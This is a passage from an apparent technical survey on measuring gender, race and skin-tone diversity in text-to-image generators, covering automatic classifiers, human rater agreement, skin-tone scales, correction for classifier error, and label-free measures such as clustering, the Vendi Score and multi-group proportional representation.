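A face classifier, such as FairFace or DeepFace, finds a face in the picture, crops it, and passes it to a neural network trained on labelled photographs. The network gives each category a probability, and the most probable category becomes the label. If the program finds no face, it can leave the image out.

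The second method matches images to captions. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, converts both into lists of numbers that are close together when the picture and caption match. The researcher compares each image with "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and takes the closer one. CLIP processes the whole image, so clothes and surroundings can influence the result. With only these two captions to choose from, the method also assigns a gender to images that show no person.

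Researchers can also use a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images, to classify the people in a picture. Mucher and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign each person's "apparent race/ethnicity" to exactly one of five categories and reply with only the category's name. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that these models are biased away from "female" when a picture leaves gender open. Their judgments of single images can also differ sharply from people's. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), people and models rated how stereotyped images were, and their ratings correlated at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age taken together. Yet people gave one picture, of someone driving a golf cart, an average of 4.25, while the model Qwen3-VL gave it 0.

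Finally, people can do the labelling. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), a study of generated videos, used three raters per video, let them answer "Other" or "Can't answer", and took the majority's label. Researchers usually report how well raters agree with Cohen's kappa or a relative of it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters each call 90% of faces White, they will agree on about 82% of them even if they assign the labels at random. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5. The four raters in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* reached a kappa of 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race.

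### Seven gender detectors on the same 6,000 images

Some earlier studies had reported that automatic gender labels agreed with people's judgments 98% or 99% of the time. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on the same images. They wrote 100 neutral prompts covering professions, personalities, activities, objects and places, and made 20 images per prompt with each of three open models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Two people labelled all 6,000 images. Their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.86, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

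The raters could not assign a gender in 12.48% of the images, because these showed no person, several people or no visible face. Lyu and colleagues call such images "low-quality" and exclude them, which makes sense for counting. But an image that doesn't reveal gender may be a success by another standard, since Hutchinson and colleagues recommended showing a doctor from behind, for example, to keep the picture as vague as its prompt.

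Lyu and colleagues calculated a bias score for each generator. For each prompt, they divided the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women by their total, then averaged the results over all prompts. A score of 0 means every prompt produced equal numbers of men and women, and 1 means each prompt produced only men or only women. Based on human labels, the scores were 0.752 for Stable Diffusion XL, 0.730 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike.

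The table's last column gives the range of each detector's error in this score across the three generators, as a percentage of the score from human labels. CLIP-Prob and CLIP-Uncertain are versions of CLIP that discard doubtful images. BLIP-2 is a vision-language model, and Face++, MiVOLO and FairFace analyse faces or people directly.

| Detector | Men recognised | Women recognised | Usable images kept | Unusable images removed | Error in bias score |
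|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 100% | 0% | −8.8% to −4.0% |
| CLIP-Prob | 99.7% | 94.3% | 19.1% | 98.1% | +8.8% to +27.0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 96.5% | 37.4% | 66.2% | 45.1% | +4.7% to +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 98.8% | 88.3% | 63.7% | 38.3% | +3.4% to +5.9% |
| Face++ (two generators) | 98.1% | 77.1% | 97.9% | 71.2% | −5.9% to +2.1% |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 98.9% | 15.0% | −2.9% to +0.9% |
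| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 98.4% | 71.6% | −5.6% to +1.5% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 99.0% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 82.9% | −1.2% to +0.5% |

CLIP-Prob was the most accurate classifier, right about 98.2% of the images it labelled, but it produced the worst result. It overestimated Dreamlike's bias by 26.95%, which made Dreamlike look more biased than Stable Diffusion 3. CLIP-Prob discards any image for which CLIP's confidence is below 90%, which removed four out of five usable images and left only three or four per prompt. Chance alone raises the bias score in samples this small. A generator that produces images of men and women equally often would score 0.18 on average with 20 images per prompt, and 0.5 with three.

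All the detectors recognised men more often than women. MiVOLO missed almost one woman in five but still came within 3% of the correct bias score for every generator, because its errors on different prompts partly cancelled out. On individual prompts, its results for Dreamlike were off by an average of 0.209 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 10 percentage points in the share of women. An accurate overall score therefore doesn't guarantee that the figure for "nurse" or "engineer" is right.

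Lyu and colleagues then built CLIP-Enhance, the last row of the table. It removes images without a detectable face, and images in which a second person takes up more than half as much space as the main one. It then crops each remaining image to the main person and uses CLIP to classify their gender. Its bias scores differed from those based on human labels by 0.47% to 1.23%. However, Lyu and colleagues designed it after studying the other detectors' mistakes on these images and tested it on the same images, so it may be less accurate on images from a new generator.

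The choice of test images matters as much as the choice of classifier. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested classifiers on faces from prompts that named the group, such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace and CLIP matched the prompt more than 99% of the time on gender and 95% to 96% on race, while DeepFace matched it 93% and 88% of the time. Yet FairFace recognised only 88% of the women in Lyu and colleagues' images, which came from neutral prompts. The generators also differed, but the prompts probably explain part of the gap. A request for Black women tends to produce faces that clearly fit that label, while a neutral prompt can produce faces that viewers find hard to classify, and diversity audits need labels for those faces.

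### Agreement on race

Mucher and colleagues tested their racial labels on 300 generated images. Two team members labelled the images independently, with a kappa of 0.786 between them. Their average agreement with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.715, only slightly lower than their agreement with each other.

The raters agreed less about Hispanic faces than the overall figure suggests. For this category, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was only 0.463 among all three. When one rater chose Hispanic and another did not, the other chose White in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%. The two people also disagreed with each other about this category, as would be expected if it has no typical appearance.

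When measuring a distribution, the direction of the disagreement matters more than the kappa. Gemini tended to choose Hispanic for faces that the people considered White, which raises the Hispanic share and lowers the White one. If it had labelled as many Hispanic faces White as White faces Hispanic, the shares would have stayed the same. Mucher and colleagues therefore warn that their Hispanic figures, and the distances from census data that depend on them, are less reliable than the rest.

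Both people who labelled these images were on the research team. Google makes both Gemini and Imagen 4 Fast, one of the three generators in the audit. The check pools images from the generators, so it can't rule out that Gemini labels Google's images differently from other companies' images.

### Skin-tone scales

Skin tone seems to offer a way to avoid racial categories, because a picture does contain colours. The scale that researchers have used most is the Fitzpatrick skin type, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in the 1970s to predict how patients' skin would react to ultraviolet light, not to classify its colour. Type I "always burns and never tans", while type VI never burns. The original four types described white skin, and Fitzpatrick added types V and VI later for brown and dark skin, so the scale distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. A generated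 face has no real skin to react to sunlight, so its Fitzpatrick type can only mean that its colour resembles a swatch that someone has assigned to that type.

The sociologist Ellis Monk created the Monk Skin Tone scale for judging appearance. It has ten shades from light to dark, which raters see as flat patches or shaded spheres. Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, tested it on 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied lighting. Five trained raters from each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled each photograph. Their median label was within one step of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people.

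However, individual raters differed by region. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India placed one person at 3 to 5 on the skin tone scale, and those in the United States placed the same person at 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten raters per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that the order in which a scale presents its shades changed how uncertain raters were about their answers.

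Perceived skin tone can also depend on perceived race. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) measured real people's skin with a colorimeter, a sensor that supplies its own light, and compared the readings with ratings of their photographs. The photographs showed eight people, each pictured with three cameras. Raters seemed to make some allowance for differences between the pictures, but race and other factors biased their ratings. Measuring skin tone instead of race therefore doesn't remove race from the measurement if people do the rating.

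### Measuring colour from the pixels

A program can measure skin colour directly, without human raters. It first marks which pixels are skin, a step called segmentation, and combines their colours into one. It then converts the result to CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances between colours match the differences people perceive. In CIELAB, $L^*$ is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), $a^*$ runs from green to red, and $b^*$ runs from blue to yellow.

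Researchers often reduce these to one number, the individual typology angle:

$$\mathrm{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180°}{\pi}$$

Higher angles mean lighter skin, and one common rule puts the border between light and dark at 28°. A face with $L^* = 65$ and $b^* = 18$ has an angle of 40° and counts as light. If slightly dimmer light lowers $L^*$ to 58, the angle drops to 24° and the same face counts as dark.

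The formula leaves out $a^*$, the red component, and Cook and colleagues add that its fixed reference lightness of 50 has no theoretical support. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, propose reporting lightness together with a hue angle, $\arctan(b^*/a^*)$, which separates reddish from yellowish skin. They applied this to 10,000 faces from P2, a diffusion model trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. By their thresholds, 34.7% of the faces had dark skin but only 4.6% had skin that was both dark and yellowish, a shortage that a scale from light to dark would miss.

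Mistakes in segmentation also shift the result. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) notes that hair and dark borders can skew the estimate if the program counts them as skin. Balestri's program first estimates the colour of the light from the brightest parts of the background and corrects the picture for it. To avoid segmentation mistakes, it then maps 468 points on the face and cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It groups the remaining pixels into four clusters of similar colour, averages the largest ones, and assigns the face to the nearest shade on each scale.

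These precautions did not exclude makeup. In Balestri's images, the women's skin measured darker than the men's, and many of the women wore blush or other warm-toned makeup on the cheeks, which the program counts as skin. Balestri suggests that the makeup explains at least part of the difference.

Correcting for lighting in a photograph means estimating the skin's real colour, which a colorimeter could measure. A generated face has no colour apart from the one in the picture, so correcting it means estimating what skin tone a viewer would infer. The result is another perceived attribute, even though a formula produced it, and the correction should be judged by whether it matches what viewers see.

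### People and models on the Monk scale

Maurya and colleagues compared three vision-language models with 60 people on the photographs that Schumann and colleagues had published. The models and the people assigned each photograph a number from 1 to 10, and Maurya and colleagues treated Monk's labels as correct. The middle column below shows how often the assigned number fell in the same broad group as Monk's label: light (1 to 3), fair (4 to 6) or dark (7 to 10).

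| Rater | Average error (steps) | Correct group | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% | 0.57 |
| Best person | 1.20 | 72% | 0.60 |
| Average person | 1.46 | 59% | 0.34 |

GPT-5 mini did better than each of the 60 people individually. They were volunteers who scanned a QR code at a university in Munich. Schumann and colleagues got close agreement with Monk by taking the median of 25 labels from trained raters. So the result supports using a good model instead of a single untrained volunteer, but it doesn't show that a model beats a trained panel.

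GPT-4o mini also gave no usable answer for about a quarter of the queries, which its scores exclude. More importantly, all the photographs show real people. Maurya and colleagues later used GPT-5 mini to label generated portraits, and they acknowledge that its reliability on those is unknown.

### How wrong labels change the shares

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of men and 85% of women, and a generator draws equal numbers of both. In a sample of 200 people, the classifier labels 95 of the 100 men and 15 of the 100 women as men. It therefore reports 55% men and 45% women.

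In general, let $p$ be the true share of men, meaning the share that careful human raters would find. Let $\alpha_m$ and $\alpha_w$ be the fractions of men and women that the classifier recognises. The share of men it reports is, on average,

$$\hat p = \alpha_m\, p + (1-\alpha_w)(1-p)$$

The same classifier distorts different generators in different ways:

| True share of men | Reported share | True entropy (nats) | Reported entropy |
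|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.693 | 0.688 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 95% | 91% | 0.199 | 0.303 |
| 100% | 95% | 0 | 0.199 |

When 75% of the images show men, the two kinds of mistake cancel and the measured share is correct. Above 75%, the classifier makes the generator look more diverse than it is. A generator that draws only men gets the same entropy with this classifier as generator B, which draws one woman in 20, would get with a perfect one. Mislabelling distorts the measurement most when a group is rare or absent, which are the cases diversity audits most need to detect.

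This objection does not apply to large skews. Gupta and Brown counted 76.4% men, and they argue that only an implausible amount of error could produce that figure from an even split. The formula supports their argument. Even if DeepFace never mislabelled a man, it would have had to label 53% of the women as men. That error rate would have produced about 13 mistakes in the 50 images they checked by eye, and they found two.

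Mislabelling can change the total variation distance from a reference by at most the fraction of images with wrong labels. DeepFace got race wrong for 12% of the faces from prompts that named a group, so at that rate mislabelling could create a distance of at most 0.12. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight generators, found distances for race between 0.23 and 0.81 and argues that ordinary classifier error can't explain its results. Differences of a few percentage points, however, may come entirely from labelling errors.

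### Correcting the shares

If we know how often the classifier is right about each group, we can solve the formula for the true share:

$$p = \frac{\hat p - (1-\alpha_w)}{\alpha_m + \alpha_w - 1}$$

In the example, the corrected share is $(0.55 - 0.15)/0.80 = 0.50$. This corrects the distribution but doesn't identify which images have wrong labels. With more than two groups, a matrix $C$ replaces the two rates. Its entries give the probability that the classifier assigns each label to a member of each group, so the reported shares are $\hat{\mathbf{p}} = C\mathbf{p}$ and the corrected ones are $\mathbf{p} = C^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{p}}$.

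*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) turned the two-group version into a method called Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM). It classifies several batches of images, averages the reported shares and applies the correction. It also calculates a 95% confidence interval from the variation between batches.

To test the correction, the researchers needed generators whose true shares they knew, so they paid crowdworkers to label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. According to these labels, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were women. A classifier that recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men gave an estimate of 61.0%, despite an average accuracy of about 97%. The correction gives $(0.610 - 0.017)/0.930 = 0.638$, which reduces the error from 3.2 percentage points to 0.4,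 or from 4.98% of the true value to 0.62%. With the weakest classifier tested, which recognised only 80% of women, the correction raised the estimate from 53.2% to 63.6%.

The method also improved the estimate for a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", 18.6% of its faces were women. CLIP classified 20.3% as women, and Teo and colleagues give 18.7% as the corrected figure. The formula yields 18.3% with the recognition rates they print, but that is still much closer to 18.6% than CLIP's uncorrected figure.

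They also point out that some papers had claimed improvements in fairness of between 0.32% and 2.35%, less than the smallest error they found when using the standard method on StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove the improvements were false. If the error rates stay the same, a higher reported share of women still means a higher true share. But the errors can make the wrong generator look closer to an even split, since the classifier in the example would report 50% men for a generator that really draws 44% men.

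### When the correction fails

Teo and colleagues measured their classifiers' recognition rates on real photographs. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP's rates were 99.8% for women and 97.5% for men. They report that the rates on real photographs were close to those on their generated images. But StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin were trained on CelebA-HQ, and Stable Diffusion was prompted for photographs of faces.

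CLIP recognised only 90.2% of women in Lyu and colleagues' images, which were more varied. Correcting CLIP's results with error rates measured on different images can make them less accurate. Women made up 27.6% of the people whose gender Lyu and colleagues' raters could identify. At the error rates from that study, CLIP would give an estimate of 26.7%, which is close because its mistakes about men and women nearly cancel out. Correcting this estimate with the rates from celebrity portraits would change it to 24.9% and triple the error.

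There is little evidence on how well labels on real photographs carry over to generated ones. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* compared the gender signal inside one model for real and synthetic pictures. The correlation between the two was 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, but the result for nurses could be due to chance because there were only ten images per condition.

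Recognition rates may also differ between prompts, although the formula assumes they don't. CLIP uses the whole picture, so it could plausibly recognise 95% of women in nurses' uniforms but only 75% of women in mechanics' overalls. A single correction for both would then leave some stereotyping in the results that came from the classifier, not the generator.

Even when the rates are correct, dividing by $\alpha_m + \alpha_w - 1$ magnifies random error. For the classifier in the example, a margin of 5 percentage points grows to about 6. For CLIP-Uncertain, which recognised 37% of women, it would grow to about 15. If a classifier that normally mislabels 5% of men as women labels only 2% of the images as women, the corrected share of women is negative, a sign that the rates don't fit the images.

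An auditor can estimate how often a classifier recognises each group correctly by having people label a random sample of the generator's own images. This works well for common groups. But if only 5% of a generator's doctors are women, a sample of 200 images will contain about ten, and one more mistake will lower the estimated recognition rate for women by about ten percentage points. Adding images from prompts that ask for female doctors can make the estimate more reliable, but those women may be easier to recognise than the ones who appear when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

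## Measuring diversity without demographic labels

A classifier has to assign every face to a category, and its mistakes distort the measured share of each group. Some researchers avoid this by comparing the images with one another. If a hundred pictures of doctors all look alike, the set has little variety, and researchers can tell this without deciding which group each doctor belongs to. It is hard to ensure that the comparison measures how similar the people look, and not how similar the lighting, background or style is.

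The comparison usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network such as CLIP produces from an image. Similar images get similar numbers, so a program can treat each image as a point and measure the distances between points.

### Clusters built from identity prompts

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) introduced the cluster method in *Stable Bias*, a study of three generators popular in early 2023. They looked for visual features that viewers associate with social groups, instead of labelling each invented person. Their online demo on Hugging Face describes their subject as "dataset-level trends" in those features. The method has four steps.

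1. Generate images with identity terms. The prompts followed the pattern "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". Four options for gender (woman, man, non-binary person or just "person") and 17 for ethnicity, including none, gave 68 prompts. Ten images per prompt from each generator made 2,040 images.

2. Embed the images. Luccioni and colleagues used BLIP, a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked it "What word best describes this person's appearance?" They kept the network's internal numbers as well as its answer, because the question helped to focus those numbers on the person.

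3. Group the embeddings into clusters. The program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least spread, until a chosen number remains. The main analysis used 24 clusters, and others used 12 or 48.

4. Generate images without identity terms, and assign each one to the nearest cluster. Luccioni and colleagues made 210 images for each of 146 occupations with each generator, about 92,000 in total.

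Diversity is then the entropy of the cluster shares, with clusters in place of demographic groups. The table gives the results for the occupations. The first two columns express this entropy as the equivalent number of equally common clusters, out of 12. The third gives women's share of the captions that mentioned a gender, using captions that a separate program wrote for each image. The last gives the share of images in clusters that had "woman" among their two most common gender terms, averaged over five groups of occupations.

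| Generator | Equivalent clusters (BLIP) | Equivalent clusters (CLIP) | Women in captions | Images in "woman" clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 33.5% | 33.6% |
| DALL-E 2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 20.0% | 17.6% |

The generators rank in the same order in all four columns. The last two columns nearly agree although they come from different networks, which is good evidence that the clusters captured gender. But the size of the differences depends on the embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks 1.9 times as diverse as DALL-E 2 with BLIP, but only 1.4 times with CLIP.

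When the prompts contained identity terms, each generator's images covered the equivalent of 10 or 11 of the 12 BLIP clusters. So all three could produce images of varied people when prompted to, but produced a narrower range by default. Part of this difference comes from the method, because Luccioni and colleagues formed the clusters from the identity images and merged the smallest ones.

The identity terms also help interpret the clusters. One of the 24 clusters held 40.1% of all the occupation images. The identity images in it came mainly from prompts that combined "White", "Caucasian" or no ethnicity term with "man" or no gender term. So the people these generators drew by default often resembled the ones they drew when asked for white men.

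Luccioni and colleagues then compared the clusters with American labour statistics. In the middle fifth of occupations ranked by women's share of workers (47.1%), the "woman" clusters held 32.2% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6.0% of those from DALL-E 2. In the top fifth (86.8%), they held 83.0% and 56.3%. Clusters associated with the term "Black" held between 3.4% and 5.3% of DALL-E 2's images in every group of occupations, even the one in which 22.1% of workers are Black.

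These generators are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. Lin and colleagues, for example, used demographic clusters in their experiments on celebrity portraits.

### What the clusters contain

Clusters can capture differences in appearance that a fixed list of categories would hide. In the 48-cluster version, two clusters shared "Latinx" as the most common ethnicity term and "woman" as the most common gender term, but the women in them had different skin tones and hair. A classifier with a single Hispanic category would put these women together or move some of them to another category. Not having to decide who counts as Hispanic is an advantage, because Mucher and colleagues' raters agreed poorly about Hispanic faces.

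Comparing the clusters with labour statistics loses some of this advantage, because it means turning them back into labels. A cluster counts towards the "Black" total if "Black" is among its four most common ethnicity terms. One such cluster has "Southeast Asian" as its top term, and it contains about 40% of the images in that total. The gap between DALL-E 2 and the workforce is probably too large for this counting rule to explain, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

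The clusters also partly separate the generators from one another. In the 12-cluster version, one cluster consisted almost entirely of images from prompts with Native American identity terms, and none of its images came from DALL-E 2. All three generators had received the same prompts, so DALL-E 2's images for those prompts must have fallen into other clusters. DALL-E 2 may have drawn different-looking people, or similar people in a different photographic style. If style was the reason, a generator with a uniform style could appear to lack diversity in its people.

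Another problem is that the generators supply the examples that define each group. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical Native American headdresses in the images. If the prompt "Native American person at work" mostly produces headdresses, the resulting cluster will represent headdresses. A picture of an accountant in a suit whom viewers would perceive as Native American may then fall into a different cluster, and the measurement will miss a picture that breaks the stereotype.

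### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score needs no identity prompts or clusters. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an equivalent number of equally common species. To calculate the score for $n$ images:

1. Choose a function that gives the similarity of any two images, with 1 for identical ones.
2. Fill an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair, and divide every entry by $n$.
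3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$. Roughly speaking, each large eigenvalue corresponds to a separate bunch of similar images. The eigenvalues are never negative and always add up to 1, so they behave like shares.
4. Take the entropy of these shares and raise $e$ to that power:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If all $n$ images are identical, every entry of $K$ is 1. One eigenvalue of $K/n$ is then 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. If the images are completely dissimilar to each other, $K$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All $n$ eigenvalues of $K/n$ are then $1/n$, so the entropy is $\ln n$ and the score is $n$. Most sets score between 1 and $n$. For example, two portraits with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38.

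The score can never exceed the number of images, so a set of eight and a set of a hundred are not directly comparable.

Entropy over demographic groups is a special case of the Vendi Score. Suppose two images have a similarity of 1 if they show people of the same perceived gender and 0 if they don't. The eigenvalues are then the shares of men and women, and the score is the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy. The Vendi Score also allows similarities between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need labels.

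The Vendi Score also has an advantage over a simpler measure, the average similarity of all pairs. Suppose half the people in one set of images are Black men and half are white women, while a second set has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Two people have a similarity of 1 if they share both gender and race, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. The average similarity, counting each image's similarity to itself, is 0.5 in both sets, even though the first has no Black women or white men. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first set and 2.83 for the second. Friedman and Dieng use coloured shapes to make the same point, that the score is highest when items differ in many attributes and those attributes are uncorrelated.

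### Similar in what respect?

That example used similarities based on gender and race, which would again require labels. Without labels, researchers usually compute similarity from a general-purpose embedding, which reflects everything in the picture. Ten portraits of one man in ten different landscapes could then score as more diverse than portraits of ten very different people in front of the same grey wall.

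An experiment at Google showed how much this matters. In *Generalized People Diversity* (2024), Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues tried to make image search results more diverse by choosing nine pictures out of a hundred for each query. Human raters judged whether the nine showed a wider range of people than the standard top nine. The figures below are the percentage of sets rated more diverse minus the percentage rated less diverse.

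| Basis for choosing the pictures | Occupation searches | Close-up pictures of people |
|---|---|---|
| General embedding (CoCa) | −30.6 | +55.6 |
| Skin-tone and gender classifiers | +31.1 | +42.1 |
| PATHS | +57.4 | +53.6 |

The occupation searches returned many drawings, clip art and pictures in which people were small. Choosing the most varied pictures by the general embedding therefore increased variety in style and composition, but made the people less diverse than before. The same embedding worked well when a person filled nearly every picture. This is encouraging for generated portraits, but a prompt such as "a doctor at work" can leave the setting as open as the person, so the embedding might measure variety in the settings instead of the people.

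PATHS, the method that did well on both, is an embedding designed to represent people and little else. Its designers started with CoCa, a network like CLIP that represents images and text in the same space. They embedded phrases such as "Buddhist doctor", which combine a noun for a person with an adjective for one kind of diversity. From CoCa's 1,408 dimensions, they kept only the 12 directions in which these phrases vary most. They then used phrases such as "bride at the beach" to find and remove directions that represent the background.

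The filtering was only partly successful, as a good deal of information about the setting remained. Simple classifiers still scored 80% on distinctions such as indoors versus outdoors, down from 96%, where chance is 50%. On distinctions between people, such as female versus male doctors, their score fell from 97% to 91%.

In the last stage, the researchers showed annotators in Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines 30,000 sets of three pictures and asked them to pick the person who differed most from the other two. The researchers then adjusted the embedding so that its distances better matched the answers.

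People also give some attributes more weight than others when they judge similarity. One test used a hundred sets of three people, in which one person differed from the other two in perceived gender and another differed in skin tone. The annotators' consensus was that gender made the bigger difference in 81 sets and skin tone in 11. In a handful of further examples, a hijab counted for more than skin tone. An embedding that reproduces these judgments would give a mix of light-skinned men and women a higher diversity score than a group of men with varied skin tones. The designers of a label-free method therefore still decide which differences count, but their decision is harder to see than a list of categories. Only eight annotators rated the final results, and the study did not test PATHS on generated images.

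### Do people agree with the scores?

Which of two sets of images is more diverse has no clear answer unless the question names an attribute. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) showed this using image sets with a predetermined right answer. For example, a set of roses in eight colours is more diverse in colour than a set of eight kinds of red flower. When the instructions didn't mention an attribute, people gave the intended answer 26.7% of the time for sets of eight images, no better than chance. Naming the attribute raised this to 53.3%, and asking people to count the different colours in each set before answering raised it to 77.9%.

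Albuquerque and colleagues used the counting question to compare five generators, including Imagen 3, DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1. They tested 86 combinations of an object and an attribute, such as apples and colour. For each comparison, five raters looked at two sets of eight images, each set from a different generator. The full study collected 24,591 judgments from 20 people, who agreed closely with one another.

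These judgments provided a test for the Vendi Score. Excluding ties, the score matched the raters' choice in about 65% of comparisons, where guessing would achieve 50%. Accuracy rose to about 80% in the most clear-cut comparisons, where the raters' counts differed by more than four, but these made up only 24% of the data. The score was also poor at recognising ties. It can detect a generator that draws nearly the same picture every time, but it is unreliable for choosing between two generators with moderately varied output.

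The choice of embedding made little difference over the full set of comparisons. Some of the networks accept a question along with the image, which should direct the embedding towards the relevant attribute. But asking about the attribute gave no consistent improvement over asking the unrelated question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The question that Luccioni and colleagues asked BLIP may therefore not have helped either. Their BLIP clusters separated the identity terms somewhat better than CLIP clusters did, but this could be due to the network rather than the question.

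Albuquerque and colleagues excluded people from their prompts, so their study doesn't show whether the 65% or 80% figure would hold for portraits. They suggest that the same procedure could measure demographic diversity without classifiers. Researchers would then not have to fix the categories in advance. But a rater who counts the skin tones in eight portraits is still sorting them into groups, even if each rater chooses their own groups.

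*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well generators depict 300 cultural items, from dumplings to festivals, reports a less favourable result for the Vendi Score. For three generators, the score's correlation with human ratings of cultural representativeness was between −0.02 and 0.03. However, the raters judged how likely they were to find what a single image showed in their own country, and a set of images can be varied but inaccurate. The result is a reason not to use diversity as a substitute for cultural accuracy, but it doesn't tell us how well the score measures diversity.

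### When the scorer and the generator share training data

Rege and colleagues raise a more general objection, which they call "generative entanglement". A score may be misleading if the generator and the network that scores it learned from the same images. When they scored how well images matched a text, Stable Diffusion models did especially well if the scorer was a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images that Stable Diffusion was also trained on. They suspect that the overlap is the reason.

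Their own figures suggest it is at most part of the reason. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, beat DALL-E 3 by 0.021 with the LAION scorer, and by 0.007 and 0.002 with two scorers trained on other data. The lead shrank without the overlap but didn't disappear. The scorers also differ in more than their training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the overlap.

Overlap is common in diversity measurement too. Luccioni and colleagues report that CLIP helped guide the training of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and helped filter the training data of all three generators they studied. BLIP, the network they preferred, was trained partly on LAION-400M, an earlier dataset in the LAION series.

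How this would affect a measurement of people is uncertain. Suppose the shared data contain few pictures of Pacific Islanders. The generator may draw them all with much the same face, and the scorer may be bad at telling their faces apart. If a better generator then drew them with realistic variety, the score might not reflect the improvement. This mechanism is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

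Unlike a classifier, an embedding has no error rate to estimate and correct for, because there is no correct distance between two faces. The best available check is to repeat the measurement with networks trained on different data and see whether the ranking of the generators changes. Luccioni and colleagues also built a search tool that compared images by small visual patterns, using a vocabulary drawn from the generated images. This removes the overlap, but they used the tool only to explore the images.

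### Finding the missing group

The Vendi Score gives the same result to a generator that draws only men as to one that draws only women, if their images are otherwise equally varied, so it can't identify who is missing. Clusters from identity prompts partly indicate who is missing through the terms attached to them. Researchers can also combine similarity with labels, as Mucher and colleagues do when they measure how alike the people within one racial group look.

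Multi-group proportional representation (MPR) looks directly for the subgroup whose share departs most from a reference. For a generator's output $G$ and a reference distribution $R$, *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* defines it as

$$\mathrm{MPR}(\mathcal{C}, G, R) = \sup_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big| \mathbb{E}_{G}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{R}[c(x)] \Big|$$

Each function $c$ assigns a number to an image $x$. In the simplest case, the number is 1 if the person belongs to a particular subgroup and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two averages is then the gap between that subgroup's share of the output and its share of the reference. MPR is the largest gap among the subgroups in the collection $\mathcal{C}$. The reference can vary with the prompt; for example, it can include only men for "a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete".

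We can compare the output that is half Black men and half white women with a reference that has 25% in each of the four combinations of race and gender. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only men, women, Black people and white people, every gap is zero and so is MPR. If we add the four combinations, MPR rises to 0.25, and Black women are one of the subgroups with this gap. If we also allow any union of combinations, MPR rises to 0.5, which is the total variation distance.

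A larger collection finds more hidden gaps but also more false ones. Suppose 100 subgroups each have a true share of 1%. In a sample of 100 images, at least one subgroup will usually appear four or more times, so MPR will show a gap of at least three percentage points even though the generator matches the reference exactly. The paper proves that the possible error grows with the complexity of $\mathcal{C}$ and shrinks with the number of images. Its remedy is to use simpler functions when there are many attributes, such as decision trees that combine only two or three of them.

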